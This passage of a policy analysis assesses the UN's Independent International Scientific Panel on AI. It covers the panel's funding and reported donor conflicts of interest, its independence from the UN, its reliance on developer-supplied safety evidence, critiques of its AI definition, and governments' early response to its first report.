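Interests can also be non-commercial. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and when Britain asked how the panel would avoid duplicating that report, Ressa said the panel had relied on the report's synthesis of risks and impacts. Reusing a recent review saves time, and the panel cites it. But where the panel's report agrees with it, governments should not count the two as independent judgements.

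### Donors and the Byline Times report

The resolution gave the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI no new money, and the panel relied on help from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund. The panel acknowledges that it could not have done its work without them, but it does not state the amounts, the conditions, or the split between cash and in-kind help. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is no evidence of improper influence. They do find it awkward that a panel concerned about the concentration of AI in rich countries and firms depends on three rich governments and a private fund founded with technology wealth.

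The criticism sharpened in September, four days after the brief on OpenAI's agents, when the British newspaper Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). The article reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses, naming OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

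A conflict of interest is a reason for doubt whichever way the findings go, though even an acknowledged conflict does not prove that a donor changed a finding. The brief is so critical of OpenAI's security that it is hard to read as a favour to the company's investors, but a donor with a stake in one company might not mind criticism of another. The panel would have been in a stronger position if readers had learned of these ties from its own published register rather than from a newspaper.

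Tucker and colleagues suggest that donors pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular piece of work. Fully public funding would remove more of the suspicion, but a panel that depends on the UN's regular budget can be left with vacant posts, as the radiation committee has been. Governments eased the UN's wider cash problem slightly on 30 June, when they agreed to a trial under which the UN no longer has to return "unspent" money that it never received. The trial does not give the panel a budget, and Bengio asked governments at the June session to pay for more meetings like the one in Madrid.

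### Independence from the UN

Governments had been unwilling to entrust the panel's secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but that office now coordinates it, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The panel says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to be more clearly separated from the office, because the office has its own policies to promote.

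The panel's report says that a Global Fund on AI, which the Secretary-General has proposed, "may help" countries to pool money, data and computing power. The wording is mild, but it supports a proposal by the official who recommended all 40 panel members for appointment. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* treats the fund as the panel's answer to the concentration of AI and doubts that it is enough, since a country can build its own data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. The panel could have avoided the argument by comparing several ways of sharing resources and what is known about each.

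### Relying on companies for evidence

The panel acknowledges that developers design most safety tests themselves, and that even government experts mainly receive the results that companies choose to share. Assurance of safety therefore depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel then relies on the same kind of evidence for its own claims about capabilities, without explaining how it corrects for possible bias. This criticism is partly fair, because the scores on Humanity's Last Exam come from Scale AI, a company that sells data to AI developers. But the panel took its FrontierMath scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and it cites METR on the length of tasks AI can complete. Neither Epoch AI nor METR is a developer, though both need access to companies' models.

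The panel cannot demand more. It can only say how much weight each source deserves, which would be more useful than some of its supporters' claims. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN under-secretary-general who coordinates the secretariat, said in the UN press release for the launch that the realities the panel described were now "independently verified". The panel reviews existing research and does not test AI systems, so it could not have verified them in that sense.

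### A definition that leaves out the developers

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the report's definition of AI. The panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and infer from inputs how to produce outputs, but it mentions neither design nor objectives. Salvaggio compares this with older definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people had designed to operate with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases but still mentioned objectives, and the EU's AI Act restored the idea of design.

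Salvaggio argues that governments may repeat this omission in policy and pay less attention to the people who decide what a system is for. He links the wording to Bengio's concern about AI acting in unforeseen ways, and says that such warnings also advertise the companies' products.

Salvaggio is right that the definition leaves out something important, because somebody chose the objective towards which a system "learns". But the rest of the report does discuss developers. The panel found that private firms produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025 and that they decide on training data, safeguards and release. He himself quotes a passage that traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". At the launch, Bengio said that humans develop the technology under rules and incentives that societies can change.

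The panel's definition also has no legal force, and EU law already contains a different one. The omission would matter more if countries without AI laws adopted the panel's wording, but the members could easily correct it in the 2027 report.

### Praise before the report, and requests it could not meet

About thirty governments and four groups of states spoke at the June session, and nearly all praised the panel. The report came out twelve days later, so their praise shows goodwill towards the panel, not agreement with its findings.

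Governments also wanted different things from the panel. The Group of 77 and China asked for concrete recommendations on access to technology, finance and technology transfer. Speaking for itself, China wanted them to be "practical, effective, and actionable". India and Switzerland warned the panel not to prescribe policy. Bengio answered that the panel makes no recommendations, because they would quickly politicise it. This follows the resolution, but it leaves many developing countries without the help they have sought since the negotiations began. They may find the report credible but not relevant enough to their decisions.

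On 1 July, a reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine AI models before release. The US government had just let Anthropic restore two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an export-control order had kept them offline for 18 days. Ressa replied that leaving out recommendations made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

António Guterres was less restrained. "We can no longer say we did not know," he said at the launch (UN News, 2026), and he told governments not to wait. His urgency helped publicise the report, but it may also have made it easier for governments that oppose global rules to see the findings as part of a campaign for such rules.

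Press coverage stressed the danger too. A Reuters story, published in The Express Tribune as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), began with the lack of any guarantee against catastrophic harm. It also reported that the UN's telecommunications agency, with political and technology leaders, had announced the AI for Good Global Commission on the same day. The commission gives governments with few AI specialists another UN-linked group to follow. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, are to co-chair it.

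In China, Xinhua reported the launch without criticism, and Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) discussed the findings within a week. These are signs that the report drew attention in China, but not that Chinese officials have changed anything because of it.

### Geneva and the American response

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, five days after governments received the report. South Korea had asked to see it in advance so that delegates could prepare. Estonia and El Salvador, which co-chaired the meeting, had planned to involve panel members in the thematic discussions as well as the formal presentation.

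The Dialogue has no power to make or enforce rules, so it could do little with the panel's findings. It ended with a summary by the co-chairs rather than a negotiated text in which governments accepted or rejected the findings. The EU came closest to an endorsement when it described the panel's work as a factual baseline, but that statement was about how governments should use the evidence and did not show any government using it.

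The Trump administration objects to the UN's involvement in AI but has so far said little about the panel's findings. The transcript of the June session records no American speaker. President Trump attacked global AI rules at the UN the day after the panel released its brief on an American company's agents, but as reported, neither his speech nor the American one in Geneva disputed a particular finding.

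### Early standing

The panel has strong formal endorsement for a body that first met in March 2026. The General Assembly created it without a vote, and only two states opposed the list of members. But governments endorsed the panel before it had published anything, and no procedure requires them to take a position on its reports.

Experts from 37 countries wrote the report, and most of the world's governments sent representatives to hear about it, but the UN panel lists only three governments as donors. The IPCC also began with few active members and a small budget, but it could ask every participating government to help review and approve its text. The UN panel needs less from governments, so they have less reason to feel responsible for it.

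The evidence is weakest on whether governments use the panel's findings. So far it consists mainly of speeches, requests for further briefs and the time ministers gave the findings in Geneva. Five months is a short time to judge by, but the IPCC's first report, in 1990, led the General Assembly to open treaty talks before the end of that year. Many governments were already seeking a climate treaty then, whereas the resolution on the AI panel calls for nothing stronger from the 2027 Dialogue than "common understandings". That Dialogue, the second, is due to meet in New York in May, when governments will have the panel's first full annual report and will have had nearly a year to act on the preliminary one.
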